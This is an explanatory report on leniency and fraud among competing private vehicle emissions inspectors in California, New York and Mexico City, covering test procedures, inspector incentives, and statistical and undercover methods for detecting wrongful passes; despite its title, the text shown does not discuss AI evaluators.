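# Leniency and fraud among competing private vehicle emissions inspectors, and what they imply for paid AI evaluators

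## How private emissions inspection works

Vehicle emissions inspection periodically checks whether a car in use still meets legal limits on the pollutants in its exhaust. Standards for new cars help reduce air pollution, but engines and exhaust equipment wear out, and a car with a failed catalytic converter (the device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones) can emit many times what it did when new. In the United States, the federal Environmental Protection Agency requires states with serious air pollution to run inspection programmes but lets them choose the design. Most states use private firms. Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that licensed many private firms, 11 that ran their own stations, one that did both and one that had licensed a private monopoly.

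Stations in California's Smog Check programme carried out 11.3 million first tests in 2025, according to the *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025) from the Bureau of Automotive Repair, the state agency that licenses the stations. Vehicles failed about 8.5% of those tests, so the pass rate, the share of first tests passed, was about 91.5%.

### The three parties

The state licenses inspection stations and wants accurate results, but the vehicle owners who pay the stations want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), a study of New York's inspection market, likens this to a standard model in economics in which a principal (the state) engages a supervisor (the station) to monitor an agent (the owner). The known weakness of such arrangements is that the supervisor and agent can make a side deal at the principal's expense. In emissions inspection, the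 deal doesn't require a cash bribe and may not even need to be spoken. The station passes the vehicle, and the owner returns for later inspections and repairs.

People who pay an expert for a diagnosis usually want an accurate one, as a house buyer does when hiring a surveyor. Car owners have less reason to want an accurate emissions inspection. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001), a study of California, points out that neither the inspection nor any repair that follows has much private value to the owner. A car with high emissions often drives well, and the owner needs a pass because the state will not renew the car's registration without one.

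That release can be worth a lot of money. In 2025, the average California inspection cost about $67, while the average recorded repair after a failed inspection cost about $757. The repair figure is rough because stations leave most repairs out of the database. Some owners will apparently pay for a fraudulent pass. The Long Beach Post's *Long Beach smog check stations linked to inspection cheating ring* reports that federal prosecutors alleged in an indictment that stations charged $120 to $300 for one, when an ordinary inspection cost $50 to $60.

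The pollution, meanwhile, affects everyone who breathes the same air, and the owner bears only a small part of the harm. A few broken vehicles produce a disproportionate share of all emissions, as the National Academies' *Some Statistical Issues in Inspection and Maintenance Evaluations* explains, so the owners with the most to gain from a lenient inspector tend to own the cars that the programme exists to catch.

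Leniency means passing cars that a correctly performed inspection would fail. Each such pass is a wrong pass. An inspector can be lenient by making generous use of the discretion the rules allow, or by breaking the test rules, which is fraud.

### Types of station

The state employs the inspectors at a government-run station, and they gain nothing if the customer comes back. Private stations come in two main kinds. A test-only station inspects cars but may not repair them, while a test-and-repair garage does both. The bureau's *Smog Check Reference Guide* (2025) allows test-only staff to reconnect a loose hose for free but forbids them to send the owner to a particular repairer. California has about 2,300 licensed test-only stations and 4,500 test-and-repair garages, and in 2025 the test-only stations carried out roughly 60% of first tests. The state also contracts with a few dozen referee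 stations, which settle disputes and examine unusual vehicles.

California's test-only stations compete for customers just as its garages do. In its 1990s guidelines for stricter programmes, the Environmental Protection Agency instead favoured a centralised network of test-only stations run by a contractor, so that nobody who tested a car could profit from repairing it. Many states resisted, citing the length of the agency's preferred test and the longer drive for motorists. Wenzel, Singer and Slott, in *Some Issues in the Statistical Analysis of Vehicle Emissions* (2000), add that the repair trade, which expected to lose business, had political power. The agency gave way and let states use other methods if they could show the same reduction in emissions. A single-operator market is an area in which one firm does all the inspections, usually after winning a public tender.

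### The tailpipe test

A tailpipe test measures the pollutants in a car's exhaust. Under the bureau's *Smog Check Manual* (2025), the inspector first identifies the car to the testing machine, by bar code where possible, and checks that the engine is at its normal operating temperature. The engine must then idle for at least three minutes. In the more polluted parts of California, the inspector puts the driving wheels on a dynamometer, a sort of treadmill for cars, inserts a probe in the tailpipe, and runs the car at 15 miles an hour under a heavier load and at 25 under a lighter one. The machine measures hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and the car fails if any of the three exceeds its limit. Elsewhere, and for cars unsuited to a dynamometer, the inspector runs the engine with the car out of gear, first at 2,500 revolutions a minute and then at idle. If the car fails this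 simpler test, the software prompts the inspector to condition the engine again and then starts a second-chance test.

The inspector also looks under the bonnet for emissions equipment that is missing, modified, disconnected or defective, and checks for smoke and fuel leaks.

Inspectors can use discretion at several points. Catalytic converters work badly when cold, so a well-warmed car gives a cleaner reading. The manual requires a warm engine and forbids any attempt to superheat the converter, but inspectors have some discretion between those limits. Hubbard lists warming up the car as one way inspectors influence results, and being lenient in the visual check under the bonnet as another.

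Inspectors can also choose whether to accept a bad test run. Pierce and Snyder describe the rules in New York, where a dynamometer test in 2003 lasted four minutes. A car met the limit for a pollutant if its reading for either the full four minutes or the last 150 seconds fell below the threshold. If it failed, the inspector could run a second test, to allow for measurement error or a cold engine. The inspector could also abort the first test twice, in case the driving had strayed from the prescribed pattern or the machine had malfunctioned, and did not have to report aborted runs to the state. An inspector could therefore learn that a car was about to fail, and by how much, before reporting any result. California's rules are stricter. The machine ends the inspection once a dynamometer test has restarted more than twice, and the inspector must enter a reason for an abort.

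### The on-board diagnostic test

Most programmes now inspect newer cars by reading the fault records stored in the car's computer. New York began testing cars of model year 1996 and later this way in 2004. California now uses the tailpipe test mainly for cars built before 2000, and the machines that perform it handled about 7% of first tests in 2025.

The car's computer tracks more than 50 aspects of the engine and its emissions controls. When it detects a malfunction that would push emissions above 1.5 times the standard for a new car, it stores a fault code and switches on the "check engine" light. At the station, the inspector plugs a cable into a socket near the dashboard, and the software reads three main things: the stored codes, whether the computer is commanding the light to come on, and the state of the readiness monitors. These monitors record whether the car has finished its self-tests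 of the emissions equipment. Without them, the inspector couldn't tell a car with no faults from one that had not yet tested for them.

The test predicts high emissions rather than measuring them. It is quicker and cheaper than a tailpipe test, and it leaves the inspector much less to decide because the software compares the data with the standard. The inspector still judges whether the warning light works, carries out the visual check, and controls which car is connected.

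### Ways of passing a failing car

The mildest method is to repeat a marginal test until it gives a good reading. Each run may look proper on its own, and Pierce and Snyder call the practice one of "questionable legality". A bolder inspector aborts the test and temporarily adjusts the car or the exhaust sample, which lowers the reading for a few minutes without fixing the fault. If the abort goes unreported, the state's database holds only a pass, whereas letting the car fail and then recording a much cleaner second test with no repair in between would leave two inconsistent results.

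In the second method, the inspector tests a clean donor car and records its emissions under the dirty car's registration. In the California Code of Regulations' *Section 3340.1* this is "clean piping", and a related trick, "clean gassing", feeds the machine a substitute gas. The practice survived the move to on-board diagnostics as "clean plugging", in which the data come from another car's computer or some other source. The Bureau of Automotive Repair (2026) accused one station of certifying 15 cars this way between January and May 2024. Using a donor car works however dirty the failing car is, because the failing car need not take part in the test.

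The third method is to clear the fault codes, which an owner can do without the inspector's help. This turns off the warning light, but it also resets the readiness monitors, and a car with too many incomplete monitors fails. *Types of Vehicle Testing*, CT Emissions' guide to Connecticut's programme, says that completing them normally takes about a week of mixed town and motorway driving. In that time the computer will often detect the fault again. The method works where the rules allow an incomplete monitor, which can be reasonable because some cars complete a monitor only under unusual driving conditions. California has let petrol cars from 2000 onwards pass with the fuel-vapour monitor incomplete, and those from 1996 to 1999 with any one monitor incomplete. The bureau's *New OBD readiness monitor regulations explained* acknowledges that such exemptions let some cars pass with a malfunctioning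 emissions system. A rule in force since October 2025 requires every monitor to be complete where feasible, but the bureau is keeping the old criteria while it gathers data.

### The repair garage's two incentives

A garage that both tests and repairs cars has a reason to fail cars that should pass, because it can then charge for the repairs. It also usually keeps the customer after a failed test. In the 1992 California data that Hubbard studied, more than 90% of cars that failed were reinspected at the same firm, usually on the same day. California now requires garages to state on the written estimate that the customer may go elsewhere for repairs and later inspections.

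The same garage also has a reason to pass cars that should fail, because an owner who gets a failing result and a bill may go elsewhere next time. Most garages pay inspectors partly by the job, so both incentives can influence the inspector doing the test.

Pierce and Snyder argue that the second pressure is much stronger. In New York, an owner who had spent more than $450 on repairs could get a one-year exemption, which limited what a garage could earn from failing a car. They compare this with the estimated $2,089 a year that servicing and repairing a five-year-old Chevrolet TrailBlazer would bring in. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference. The $2,089 is revenue before costs, and no garage can count on getting all of it. Owners can also choose to spend more than the repair limit to fix the car. In California, where the equivalent limit is $650, about a third of the unsubsidised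 repairs on record in 2025 cost more than that. Still, a garage earns money from a repair after a fail only once, while a loyal customer returns every year, so keeping the customer can be worth more even if the garage gets only part of the $2,089.

*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that customers could generally induce Californian inspectors to help them pass, and that private firms failed cars at only about half the rate that state officials would have. The exception was late-model cars inspected at new-car dealers, which were no less likely to fail than in the officials' own tests. A warranty covered emissions repairs on these cars, so a fail cost the owner little and the dealer could do the repair without offending them.

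A test-only station sells no repairs, so it can't gain repair work by failing a clean car. It also has no servicing business to protect. But it still wants the owner's next inspection fee, and banning repairs doesn't remove that motive for leniency.

### Why honest inspectors make errors

Even an honest, careful inspector will pass some cars that should fail and fail some that should pass, because a car's emissions vary from test to test. Readings shift with the temperature of the engine and converter, the load, the weather and the fuel. Some faults are also intermittent. A partly worn converter may work only when very hot, and a sensor may fail on one run and recover on the next. Wenzel, Singer and Slott cite a study of repeated laboratory tests in which the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions of malfunctioning cars changed more than sevenfold between tests, under carefully controlled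 conditions. Cars in good order varied far less. *Motor Vehicle Emissions Variability* (1996) attributes the variation to the vehicles rather than the test procedure, and concludes that only multiple tests can reliably identify cars with such variable emissions.

Repeating a test only after a fail, however, biases the result toward passing. If a car has a probability *p* of passing any one run, and runs are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A dirty car with a 30% chance of passing a single run has a 51% chance over two runs and about 66% over three. A clean car that fails 10% of single runs would fail two in a row only 1% of the time. Retesting protects owners of clean cars, as intended, but it also passes many dirty cars.

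*Short-term Emissions Deterioration in the California and Phoenix I/M Programs* (Wenzel, Singer and colleagues, 2004) examined cars that returned for a new inspection within three months, often because the owner was about to sell. In California, 5% of the cars that had passed at the first attempt now failed, as did 20% of those that had failed and then passed. The rates were even higher in Phoenix, where testing was centralised and garages had no part in it, and the researchers concluded that variation in a car's emissions from test to test was a likelier cause than faked passes. By their model, as many as 74% of the cars that failed at first in Phoenix passed a retest because of this variation, without being repaired. Cars about to be sold are not a random sample, and the two programmes used different tests, so the comparison does not rule out fraud by California's garages. But when a car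 fails a few months after passing, that is weak evidence against the inspector who passed it.

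## How to measure wrongly passed cars

A wrong pass looks the same as a correct one in the state's database. Neither the inspector nor the owner has a reason to report it, so researchers have to infer how common wrong passes are. They have done this by testing cars independently, looking for gaps in the recorded readings, searching for the same exhaust under several registrations, and sending in undercover customers. These methods measure different things, so their results can look contradictory. In Mexico City in the early 2000s, for example, most inspection centres seem to have sold passes, but only about one in ten owners of older cars bought one.

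### Comparing stations with an independent benchmark

The simplest approach is to have similar cars tested by someone who has no customers to please. In the early 1990s, California officials inspected about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside. Passing did not excuse the driver from the ordinary inspection, and failing carried no penalty. Hubbard compared these results with those of private inspections, holding the characteristics of the cars constant. He estimated that private inspectors' actions cut the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%.

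If that is right, 40 of every 100 cars should have failed but only 20 did. Stations wrongly passed the other 20, which is half of the dirty cars and a quarter of the 80 cars they passed. The true number could be higher, because the comparison gives only a net difference, so each clean car that a station fails by mistake cancels out one wrong pass.

The true rate of wrong passes could also be lower, because owners know when an inspection is due and can have the car repaired first, while a roadside test takes them by surprise. A car that was dirty in March but properly repaired in April is correctly passed in May, yet the comparison counts that pass as wrong.

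In *Estimated Emission Reductions from California's Enhanced Smog Check Program*, Singer and Wenzel had to estimate the effect of this preparation to work out how much pollution the programme prevented around 1999. They took 4,468 cars that officials had measured at the roadside, on average four months before the car's next inspection, and compared their emissions with those recorded at first inspections across the fleet. For most model years, emissions were higher at the roadside. Singer and Wenzel assumed that real maintenance and repair accounted for 75% of the difference, with a range of 50% to 100%, and attributed the rest to temporary preparation, fraud or bias in the roadside sample. They chose the 75% by judgement, reasoning that temporary preparation and fraud certainly happened but were not widespread enough to explain most of the difference.

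If honest repair accounts for 75% of Hubbard's 20-point gap, 5 points remain for everything else, and if it accounts for 50%, 10 points remain. This is a rough guide at best, because Singer and Wenzel studied average emissions rather than failure rates, and a newer test.

Other evidence suggests that lasting repairs were less common than they assumed. *Passing the test* (1993), an earlier study of California's roadside surveys, found the same rates of failure and of tampering with emissions equipment in areas with and without inspections. If many owners had made lasting repairs before their inspections, cars in the inspected areas should have been cleaner. The study concluded that motorists were taking steps to pass the test, and that the test did not change the idle emissions of the dirtiest cars. Some of the steps motorists took may have been short-lived tricks that they could manage without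 the inspector.

Hubbard's comparison of firms is better evidence that inspectors caused part of the gap. Chain stores such as Sears failed cars much more often than independent garages did, and firms with many inspectors failed cars more often than firms with few, even when the cars had the same characteristics. Preparation by owners could explain this only if the owners who prepared most also preferred small independent garages. Inspectors were therefore very probably helping cars pass, but the effect of their help was probably smaller than 20 points.

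California still runs the comparison, now on a larger scale. Highway patrol officers direct randomly selected vehicles to a roadside site, where about 35,000 had a voluntary test in 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) compares the results with ordinary inspections of cars from model year 2000 onwards. Stations failed 7% of these cars, slightly less than the rate for all first tests, partly because the bureau counts cars under warranty with incomplete monitors as passes. The roadside tests suggest about 15% should have failed. If that estimate is right, stations gave about 1.5 million wrong passes in two years.

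The bureau then subtracts the part of the gap that it can explain without fraud. The failure rate at stations falls from 10% to 5% over the three months before an owner's registration is due. The bureau attributes this to owners repairing their cars before the deadline, and estimates that such repairs explain 3 points of the gap. Differences in the age, mileage and location of the cars, and in the treatment of incomplete monitors, explain another 2. The bureau concludes that fraud is limited to about 5% of cars. But the gap between 15% and 7% is 8 points, so subtracting the 5 explained points leaves only 3. The 5% estimate seems to be based on a gap of 10 points, which appears in a reviewer's comment attached to the report.

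The estimate for early repair is uncertain because an owner in a hurry might choose a station known for leniency, which would also lower the failure rate as the deadline approached. Some 12,000 drivers also refused the roadside test, which may have skewed the sample. Their cars were nearly three years older on average than the cars tested, and a larger share of them (5.8% against 3.5%) had last passed at a station whose licence the state had suspended or revoked. The bureau judged that refusals did not skew the sample much, but if they did, the true failure rate is probably above 15%.

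Testing cars after they pass an inspection, instead of before it, avoids the problem of early repair, but a car may develop a fault between the two tests. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Widespread fraud’ in California’s smog test program* describes roadside tests between 2000 and 2006 on cars built before 1996. Of those that had passed an inspection within the previous year, 19% failed the tailpipe test, and further checks, such as one for fuel vapour, raised the failure rate to 31%. A spokesman for the state's air regulator called this widespread fraud. The head of the Bureau of Automotive Repair blamed owners as well as stations, since motorists could find additives and other tricks online. The stations' trade association replied that an old car's emissions can drift above and below the limit without any fraud.

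The timing of failures helps separate these explanations. If stations pass cars correctly and the cars then wear out, few should fail in the first weeks, and the number should climb steadily. But about a fifth of the Californian cars that failed and then passed were failing again within a few months, and Singer and Wenzel found that the figure was only 25% after 13 months. Wear can explain the small rise but not the high initial rate. The remaining explanations are leniency at the original pass, temporary preparation by the owner, and emissions that vary from test to test.

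A roadside benchmark is more reliable for comparing stations than for measuring overall leniency, because early repair and wear should affect most stations' customers about equally. In the bureau's latest data, cars from stations with suspended or revoked licences failed at the roadside 14 percentage points more often than cars from stations in good standing. But the gap in its previous report was only 2 points, and the stations with suspended or revoked licences change from year to year.

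### Looking for missing readings at the limit

A tailpipe test measures how much a car emits. In a large fleet, the number of cars at each emissions level should change gradually, because there is no mechanical reason for many cars to emit slightly less than the legal limit and few to emit slightly more. If the number of cars drops suddenly at the limit, inspectors may be manipulating the results.

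Pierce and Snyder looked for such drops in New York. They used only each car's first completed test of the year, so that repairs after an official fail could not affect the result. They counted the cars in each narrow band of emissions, fitted a smooth curve on either side of the limit, and measured the gap between the curves at the limit. In early 2003 there was a drop at the limit for all three pollutants.

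A drop can have an honest cause. Owners of cars just over the limit in earlier years had to repair them or take them off the road, so few may remain. Pierce and Snyder avoided this problem by studying a change in the rules. On 1 April 2003, New York tightened its limits on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides for older cars. For those built between 1983 and 1990, the hydrocarbon limit in the four-minute test went from 1.2 grams a mile to 0.8. Cars between the two limits had always been legal, so their owners had not had to repair them or take them off the road. With honest testing, these cars would still have appeared in April and would have failed.

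More than half of them disappeared from the records. The table groups the first tests of 1983–1990 cars by whether the readings would have passed the new limits, only the old limits, or neither.

| Result of first test | January–March 2003 | April–June 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under the new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Passes only under the old limits | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Fails under both | 14.7% | 15.0% |

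Before the change, cars in the first two rows passed, so the pass rate was 85.3%. It should have fallen to 70.8% once cars in the middle row began to fail, but it fell only to 79.1%. The tighter standard therefore raised the failure rate by about 6 percentage points instead of the expected 14.5.

Early repairs are unlikely to explain why the share of cars under the new limits jumped by 8 to 9 percentage points on the day of the change. The shift was already visible in the first hour of business, but repairs need appointments and sometimes parts, so their effect would have built up over weeks. Owners also had little reason to repair early, because a retest after a repair was free. Older cars made up about the same share of inspections just before the change as just after it, so owners did not rush to be inspected under the old rules.

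Many of the extra passes had very low readings, with no cluster just below the new limit. Pierce and Snyder take these low readings as a sign of donor cars or other serious manipulation. Warming up the engine or adjusting the probe would only have brought a marginal car just under the limit. A gap in the readings above the limit is therefore a better clue for investigators than a cluster below it.

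This method gives little information about the dirtiest cars. The share that failed under both sets of limits stayed at about 15%, which shows only that inspectors treated such cars much the same before and after the change. They could have been failing nearly all of them or wrongly passing a large number throughout. The method also can't separate discretion from fraud in an individual case, because an unreported aborted run and a donor car both remove a reading from above the limit. Pierce and Snyder's result describes some 3,700 stations as a group, and identifying the lenient ones would take many more tests per station than most small garages carry out.

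### Finding the same exhaust under several registrations

Testing a clean donor car in place of a dirty one can leave a trace in a centre's records. In Mexico City in 2003, the computer at an inspection centre read the exhaust directly. Technicians could not type in a reading, but they did type in the car's registration details. To pass a dirty car, a bribed technician could keep another customer's clean car connected after its own test, enter the dirty car's details and run the test again. Two readings from one car are usually more alike than readings from two different cars, so a centre that works this way will have runs of similar readings.

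Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, turned this into a statistical test. In an invented example, eight cars of the same model and age go through one lane, where the emissions limit is 100 units. Cars 2, 3, 5 and 6 are dirty, and their owners pay the technician to test a donor car instead.

| Car | True reading | Recorded reading | Source of the exhaust |
|---|---|---|---|
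| 1 | 20 | 20 | Car 1 |
| 2 | 110 | 22 | Car 1 |
| 3 | 160 | 19 | Car 1 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | Car 4 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | Car 4 |
| 6 | 170 | 82 | Car 4 |
| 7 | 90 | 90 | Car 7 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 | Car 8 |

All eight cars pass. We can fit a straight line that predicts each car's reading from the reading of the car before it. With the true readings, the slope is −0.07, so the previous car's reading barely helps to predict the next. With the recorded readings, the slope is 0.55, so when one car's reading is 10 units higher, the next car's tends to be 5.5 units higher. Seven pairs of readings are far too few to prove anything, but a centre with thousands of tests should not show a slope like that unless something connects neighbouring cars.

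Real cars differ in age, size and condition, so Oliva's regression takes account of this. In simplified form it is:

*r*ₜ = γ*r*ₜ₋₁ + β*x*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the recorded emission of one pollutant in test *t*, and *r*ₜ₋₁ is the reading from the test just before it in the same lane. The variable *x*ₜ stands for the characteristics of the car and the circumstances of the test, and *e*ₜ is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient γ corresponds to the slope in the example and should be zero at an honest centre.

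An innocent connection between neighbouring cars could also make γ positive. A company might bring in two badly maintained vans one after the other, or a poorly calibrated machine might read high all week. Oliva therefore controlled for the car's make, size, age, mileage and use, and for the time of day, the week and the individual lane. She also included readings from neighbouring lanes at about the same time. Centres spread arriving cars across their lanes, so similar cars arriving together should have affected those readings too.

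She ran the test separately for each of the 80 centres in the city's Federal District, using four gases and a random sample of the same size from each centre. At 63 of the 80, the connection between consecutive readings was statistically significant at the 5% level. If every centre had been honest, chance would have produced about four such results.

Several further checks support Oliva's reading of the result. She shuffled the order of the tests many times and found that, at 75 of the 80 centres, the real records had more close matches between neighbouring tests than the shuffled ones. The link between neighbouring tests was also stronger when they were less than five minutes apart, as it should be if the technician did not have to swap cars. A car's model year predicted its emissions less well at the more suspicious centres, which makes sense if technicians there were recording the wrong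 car's exhaust. The effect of air temperature, which influences whichever car is connected, did not weaken in the same way.

A careful technician could still escape detection. Oliva's test assumes that the donor car is tested immediately before the dirty cars in the same lane. If the technician uses a private car that never appears in the records, the test detects the substitution only when that car stands in for two or more customers' cars in a row. Oliva cites anecdotal evidence that this was uncommon in Mexico City, but technicians elsewhere could adopt the practice once they knew officials were running the test. A positive result also does not identify the dirty cars or show how many there were. The statistical evidence of cheating can be as strong for a centre that substitutes one car in fifty as for one that does it much more often.

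### Estimating how many owners paid bribes

To estimate the number of bribes, Oliva needed to know how many cars would have passed honestly. She took the tenth of centres with the least evidence of donor cars and used their records to estimate how likely a car with given characteristics was to pass. She then applied those probabilities to cars at the other centres, where more passes than predicted would suggest bribery.

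But owners could also deal with a dirty car by retesting as often as they liked within a two-month window, or by missing the deadline and risking a fine. Oliva therefore built a model of their choices. Before each attempt, an owner can take an honest test, pay a bribe and pass for certain, or miss the deadline. The owner picks the option with the lowest expected cost, allowing for some random variation in circumstances. The expected cost of an honest test includes the fee, the owner's time, and the chance of failing and having to choose again. A bribe adds to the cost of the visit but removes that chance.

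A bribed pass looks the same as an honest one, but in this model only an honest test can end in a fail. For a group of cars that all have the same honest probability of passing, *P*, the share that fails the first test is:

failures = *h*(1 − *P*)

where *h* is the share of owners who take an honest test. Suppose *P* is 60%, so that 40% of the cars would fail if everyone were honest, but the records show only 32% failing. Then *h* is 0.32 ÷ 0.40, or 80%. If the records also show that 5% of owners missed the deadline, the remaining 15% must have paid a bribe.

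A low failure rate could mean that bribes were cheap, or that owners would pay a lot to avoid spending time on a second visit. Mexico City's fees helped to separate these explanations. The first test cost 175 pesos, about $16, the first retest was free, and later tests kept alternating between paid and free. Owners therefore faced another fee after failing the second test, but not after failing the first. Oliva compared failure rates at the two attempts to estimate the bribe and the value of the owner's time separately.

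Oliva fitted the model to 17,659 older cars from the second half of 2003. She estimated that 9.6% of cases involved a bribe and that the bribe was 193 pesos, or about $18. That amount is plausible because newspapers had reported bribes of 50 to 400 pesos. The published version of the study (Oliva 2015) gives the same 9.6% but puts the bribe at $20.

The true share is probably higher. Owners of dirty cars who know which centres take bribes will tend to go there, leaving the honest centres with cars that are cleaner than their age and model would suggest. Oliva's estimate of the honest pass probability would then be too high, and the model would count some bribed passes as honest. The same error would arise if the least suspicious centres also took a few bribes.

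Small errors in that probability matter a great deal. Overall, 78.6% of tests ended in a pass, compared with 75.9% at the least suspicious centres. If those centres were honest and had typical customers, the share of bribed tests, *c*, can be found from a simple equation:

0.786 = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.759

This gives about 11%. Oliva also estimated honest pass rates from the second and third tenths of centres, where she thought dirty cars were less likely to be missing. This lowered the average honest pass probability only from 75% to 74%, but raised the estimated share of bribes to 14%. A simpler version of the model, which assumed that anyone who failed twice would then pay a bribe, gave 8%. A tenth is therefore a reasonable round figure, and more likely to be too low than too high.

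### Sending undercover customers

Undercover visits need much less inference, because the investigator knows the car should fail and can see whether it passes. In 2002, newspaper reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven randomly selected centres in Mexico City. According to Oliva, they got a certificate at six of the seven by paying a "tip" of $5 to $40. The technicians would not explain what they did, but assured the reporters it would not damage the engine.

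Seven visits are a small sample, and six successes are compatible with anything from about 42% to more than 99% of centres selling passes. But the result fits well with Oliva's evidence of donor cars at 79% of centres the following year. The two methods have little in common, so they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

It is also consistent with her estimate that only about a tenth of owners paid. The reporters had a dirty car and had set out to buy a pass. About three-quarters of the older cars in Oliva's study would have passed an honest test, and the owners of the rest could retest cheaply, so most owners had no need to pay. The reporters' visits measured how many centres were willing to sell a pass, and are weak evidence of how many passes those centres sold.

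Pierce and Snyder report that a covert audit in Salt Lake City in 2001 found nearly 10% of stations openly testing one car in place of another, a much lower figure than Mexico City's. The Salt Lake City figure covers only substitution and leaves out inspectors who adjusted the car or skipped part of the visual check, so the almost ninefold gap does not measure how much more corrupt Mexico City's centres were. Results also depend on how the visitor behaves, since someone who offers money will find more willing inspectors than someone who hands over the keys and waits.

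Inspectors may also refuse strangers favors they would do for regular customers. If leniency is a way of keeping repeat business, undercover visits will tend to understate it.

The car has to fail reliably, because a car whose emissions vary from test to test would give the inspector an innocent explanation for a pass. California therefore uses cars with planted defects. Even then, a few visits reveal little about a station that is only occasionally lenient. An inspector who wrongly passes one dirty car in ten has a 59% chance of getting through five visits without being caught (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To measure leniency across a whole market, it is better to visit many randomly chosen stations once each than to visit a few repeatedly. When the aim is instead to catch and punish offenders, officials will usually audit the stations they already suspect.

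### Matching the method to the data

The choice of method depends mainly on what the inspection records contain. If they include exact emissions readings, an analyst can check for a gap in the readings just above the legal limit at almost no cost. The evidence is much stronger when the limit changes, so a regulator that plans to tighten a standard should first make sure it stores the readings and the time of each test. It should also require stations to report aborted tests, which would show how many of the missing readings inspectors had seen and discarded.

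Oliva's test needs more detailed data: the exact order of inspections, the lane or machine used for each, and enough information about the cars to predict their emissions. But it gives a result for each station with enough inspections. It suits large centres with a steady queue better than a garage that inspects three cars a day, where the technician may have no other customer's clean car at hand to use as a substitute.

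Neither method carries over directly to on-board diagnostic tests. An analyst could search for one car's computer data under several registrations, but would miss fault codes that someone had cleared before the test. A roadside benchmark is a better way to estimate how many cars tested this way wrongly pass overall. Many American regulators already have the data for one. Federal rules require states with inspection programmes to test at least 0.5% of the vehicles subject to inspection, or 20,000 if that is fewer, on the road in each inspection cycle.

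Timing greatly affects how useful those roadside tests are. The Bureau of Automotive Repair recounts that consultants advised California in 2009 to retest cars immediately after they passed, either at the station or on the road nearby. This would remove both early repairs and later wear from the comparison. Some cars would still fail because their emissions vary, so the regulator would also need to retest a sample from stations it had good reason to trust, such as government-run ones, and subtract their failure rate. Undercover visits may be the only practical option where records are poor or officials can't stop cars on the road. A court or a newspaper reader can also understand their results without statistics.

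## How repeat customers reward lenient inspectors

In Mexico City, owners of dirty cars paid about $20 for a pass. American inspectors also seem to be lenient, but Bennett and colleagues note that undercover operations have found relatively few bribes to individual inspectors. New York's stations pay inspectors almost entirely by the hour, so passing a car leniently doesn't raise their wages. If leniency is profitable, the firm must benefit in some other way, most likely through repeat business. To test this, researchers need to know where owners went for their next inspection.

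### Who comes back

Hubbard had such records for Fresno, California. His sample was 7,519 first inspections from late August to mid-November 1992 at 29 firms along a commercial strip about three miles long and a mile wide. Every firm had a competitor within half a mile, so an unhappy owner could easily switch. California required an inspection every two years, so Hubbard searched the state's records from August to November 1990 for the same cars. He found 2,704 of them, or 36%.

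The records did not identify owners, and inspections of a car that had been sold could not show whether a customer was loyal. But a sale required its own inspection and restarted the two-year cycle, so a car sold between 1990 and 1992 would seldom appear in both periods. Hubbard could therefore assume that a car that appeared in both still had the same owner.

Of the matched cars, 1,286 had gone to one of the 29 firms in 1990. Among those that passed, 71.7% went back to the same firm in 1992, compared with 55.9% of those that failed. After accounting for price, type of firm and the age of the car, Hubbard estimated the chance of returning at 0.70 after a pass and 0.54 after a fail. A pass therefore made an owner about 30% more likely to return. Both probabilities overstate loyalty, because the sample excludes owners who had left the strip by 1992.

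Bennett and colleagues found the same pattern in New York's on-board diagnostic tests between 2007 and 2010, where a fail made owners 11% less likely to return to the station the following year. The drop in Fresno, from 0.70 to 0.54, was about twice as large, at 23%. The effect may have been smaller in New York because owners blame the inspector less for a result that comes from the car's own computer. The state also fixed the price of a test, so owners could not save money by switching.

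### Other reasons for leaving

Owners might leave after a fail for reasons unrelated to leniency. For example, they might learn from the fail that their car is in poor condition and move to a garage better suited to such cars. A fail did predict later fails. Of the cars that failed in 1990, 41.8% failed again in 1992, compared with 16% of those that had passed, and the gap was still 12 to 14 percentage points among cars of the same age and make. If owners moved for this reason, those who switched after a fail should have chosen different firms from those who switched after a pass. Hubbard found no significant difference between their choices.

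People who often change garages may also drive worse cars, which would link failing to switching even if neither caused the other. Hubbard checked this with 263 cars whose previous inspection had been outside Fresno County, reasoning that their owners were more mobile than most. These cars were no more likely to fail than those of longer-term residents, after accounting for age, make and the firm that inspected them. But with so few cars, he could have missed a modest difference.

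The records show no sign that owners stayed away after a fail because they expected the inspector to be harsh if they came back. Cars that returned to the same firm were about 6 percentage points less likely to fail than cars that went elsewhere, and Hubbard found that this gap did not differ significantly between cars that had failed before and cars that had passed. Inspectors may have been helping familiar customers, but owners whose cars gave little trouble may also have been more likely to stay.

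### The effect on other customers

A firm that fails a car can also lose the business of people who hear about it. Owners in Fresno could not look up a firm's failure rate, because regulators had kept the figures from being published, but they could ask friends and neighbours. Hubbard therefore modelled each owner's choice among the 29 firms as depending on the price, the type of firm, the owner's previous result there, and the firm's failure rate across all its customers.

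Failing an inspection at a firm deterred a car owner from returning as much as a $22.42 price increase would have, when the average inspection cost about $29. A 10-percentage-point higher failure rate at a firm deterred owners as much as a $4.67 price increase. Owners behaved as if they knew of about two inspection results at each firm and had only weak beliefs beforehand, so a single result could change their minds.

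The effect was largest for independent garages. Their estimated elasticity was about −1, which means a 1% increase in the failure rate goes with a 1% fall in customers. Suppose a garage inspects 100 cars a month and fails 16. Failing one more raises its failure rate from 16% to 17%, a relative increase of about 6%, so the garage eventually loses about six inspections a month. Hubbard's average for independent garages was 5.6.

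| Type of firm | Number of firms | Average failure rate | Elasticity | Inspections lost per month for one more fail a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent garage | 8 | 19.9% | −1.06 | 5.6 |
| Service station | 7 | 15.8% | −0.38 | 2.4 |
| New-car dealer | 13 | 5.9% | −0.10 | 1.7 |
| Tune-up shop | 1 | 25.2% | −0.28 | 1.1 |

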